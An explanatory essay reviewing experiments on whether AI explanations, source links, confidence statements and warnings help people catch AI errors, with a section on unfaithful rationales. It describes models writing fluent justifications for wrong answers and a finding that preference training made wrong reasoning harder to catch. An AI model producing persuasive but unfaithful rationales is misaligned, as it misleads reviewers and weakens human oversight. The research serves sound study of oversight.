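Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and some also link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features on 308 people. Participants answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether that answer came with reasons and whether it came with links to sources.

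| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but most people with sources still accepted the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

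The best display depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, the AI was right half the time, and people with links alone got about 53 percent of all answers right, compared with 48 percent for people with explanations alone. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had responded in the same way, those with links alone would have got 69 percent right, and those with both links and explanations 74 percent. A developer could therefore justify adding explanations to links because overall accuracy would rise, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

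Links help only people who open them, and participants opened none in three-quarters of cases. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Since participants chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. In these cases, most people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

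Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared source passages with written explanations. They showed 162 people facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the fact, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

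| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Written explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the groups' average accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy was between 81 and 86 percent in every group, and the differences were not significant. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that people with written explanations accepted more than half of the errors. Readers of the passages wrongly rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers, compared with 9 percent for readers of the full article.

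The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had some reason to trust a one-sided argument. Sometimes the model didn't follow its instructions and explained why an answer was wrong, which should have helped participants. The passages were less useful for complex answers, such as a summary of a study's findings, which readers may need the whole article to check.

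*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people used evidence much more when they didn't have to leave the page to read it. In the study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a public claim or do more research. They could open two source documents on the same screen, and all but three people opened at least one. Participants reported using this evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. In an early trial, people had concentrated so much on the documents that the researchers reworded the task to make them consider the AI.

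Some participants also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict, and others saw an explanation of its uncertainty. Neither significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. But 55 to 57 percent of people with an explanation opened every document, compared with 83 percent of those without one. People seem to have relied on the explanation instead of doing some of the reading, though this did no measurable harm in this experiment. Everyone had the documents, so the study can't show how many errors people would have caught without them.

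These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can determine from a document where a study took place or whether a claim about wind turbines is false. If the hotline's screen showed the jail record with its date and the man's full name, a screener could quickly check that fact. But she could read every record in the file without learning whether a child will come to harm, so the records would help her verify the score's inputs more than the score itself.

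### Warnings and statements of uncertainty

A system can also show reviewers its confidence in a verdict. Warren and colleagues found that people used the AI's verdict 63 percent of the time when its stated confidence was high and 47 percent when it was low. By design, the AI was right equally often at both levels, so the result shows that people respond to stated confidence but does not show that this helps them find errors. Some participants found the written explanations of uncertainty confusing. In the beer-review experiment, where the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right, people who saw only the confidence did as well as people who also saw highlighted words.

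General warnings seem to do less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false AI answers. In one study, medical students who read that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who had no warning. More specific warnings look more promising. In another study, people relied on an AI more appropriately in three tasks after reading descriptions of where it tends to fail. If a county's validators found that scores are less reliable for families who have just moved there, the county could warn its screeners about this.

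### Reasons written for either answer

The hotline tool has fixed weights, so the county could calculate exactly how each input moved a score. A language model, by contrast, writes both its recommendation and its rationale as text, and the rationale may not describe the calculations that produced the recommendation. Researchers call a rationale "faithful" if it describes those calculations.

The way two research teams prepared their experiments shows that a model's explanation can have little to do with how an answer was reached. To get matching texts, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each question was right, and then why the incorrect answer was right. It wrote a fluent paragraph for both, much like the ones it wrote when simply asked the question. Irons and colleagues asked a model to justify answers that it had not just worked out, so its explanations could not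 have described how those answers arose.

These models wrote what the researchers asked for, so the experiments don't show how often rationales are unfaithful in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues cite several other studies that found rationales are often unfaithful. They add that even developers can hardly judge whether a rationale is faithful, especially without access to the model's internal workings. Many users assume that rationales are faithful. In a preliminary study, nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues interviewed treated ChatGPT's text as at least partly an account of how it reached its answer, often because the text cited a source or went step by step.

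A reviewer could still use an unfaithful rationale if it helped her tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of this, which they call error verifiability. They first ask a reader to judge an answer without its rationale. This gives four groups of cases, because the answer may be right or wrong and the reader may have judged it correctly or not. They then calculate v, the share of correct judgements with the rationale, in each group and take the average:

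verifiability = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A reader who accepts every answer scores 100 percent in the two groups with right answers and zero in the two with wrong ones. Her average across the four groups is 50 percent, the same as guessing, even if the model is right 90 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to seven language models on mathematical and factual questions, mostly using other language models as readers. More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, and the difference was mostly in their wrong answers. The researchers also followed two models through training, including a late stage that teaches a model to write answers people prefer. Some of one model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems fooled the reader when shown without a rationale. With the rationale, the reader caught 72 percent of these errors before the late stage and 60 percent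 after it. The researchers suspect that the training made bad reasoning sound better.

The researchers also tested 19 students, who judged answers to competition problems correctly 83.6 percent of the time without a rationale and 80.9 percent with one. The difference is about four judgements in 150, which could easily be chance. Most of the evidence therefore depends on whether language models are a fair substitute for human readers, and the students agreed with them only moderately. Verifiability improved when the researchers rewrote mathematical rationales after comparing them with the model's other attempts at the same problem, or rewrote factual rationales after an outside check. Changing only the style or the expressed confidence did not help.

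A reviewer who finds a rationale convincing should ask how often wrong recommendations come with equally convincing ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is right 80 percent of the time, and that a reviewer finds the rationale convincing for 95 percent of its right recommendations and 85 percent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing rationale multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by 95/85, which raises the probability only from 80 to 82 percent. An unconvincing rationale multiplies the odds by 5/15, which lowers the probability from 80 to 57 percent.

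A reviewer can learn more from a flaw in the rationale than from how persuasive it is overall. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People answered correctly 30 percent of the time after reading a contradictory explanation, compared with 17 percent after a consistent one. Most people still missed the contradictions, even though the texts were short and required no special knowledge.

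If the county gave its screeners written rationales, they could check each claim in them. A rationale might include the claims that the father lives in the home and that he has a jail record. The screener knows that the first is out of date, and she can look up the second. But even if every claim were true, she would not know whether the recommendation came from something the rationale left out.

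### Contesting, debugging and learning

Defenders reply that these experiments test only one use of explanations. Explanations can also help people contest decisions that affect them, help developers find faults in a model, and help staff learn. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases and accept that explanations may be better suited to some of these other purposes.

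The argument that explanations help people contest decisions rests more on documented mistakes than on experiments. Under Robodebt, an explanation of the averaging rule would have told Mr S, the security guard, which payslips to send. None of the experiments above gave an explanation to the person affected by a decision, so they don't show how often this works. The explanation also has to be faithful. If the county gave the father in the hotline case a plausible rationale that omitted the real reason, he would waste his appeal answering the wrong point.

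Fok and Weld cite debugging research in which explanations revealed that models had learned misleading patterns from their data. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment contained a similar clue, because many of them highlighted bone. A clinician saw this for only a few patients, but a developer could look at hundreds of heatmaps and ask why it kept happening. However, Bansal and colleagues mention a study in which explanations led even data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. The evidence is therefore stronger for using explanations to find possible problems that validators can test than for treating them as proof that a model works.

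There is little support so far for the claim that people can learn which facts matter from a model that outperforms them, and then decide better without it. The experiments on language models typically took 15 to 30 minutes, and none tested whether people judged later cases better on their own. The descriptions of where an AI tends to fail did teach people something useful about the system, but not about the task.

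Fok and Weld mention one more use for explanations, when the law requires a person to decide even though the AI is more accurate. Explanations tend to make people accept the AI's answers, which can bring the person's accuracy closer to the AI's. Supporters of the first view might welcome this. But an agency that adds explanations for this purpose is using them to reduce disagreement, so it can't also count its reviewers' agreement as an independent check on the system.
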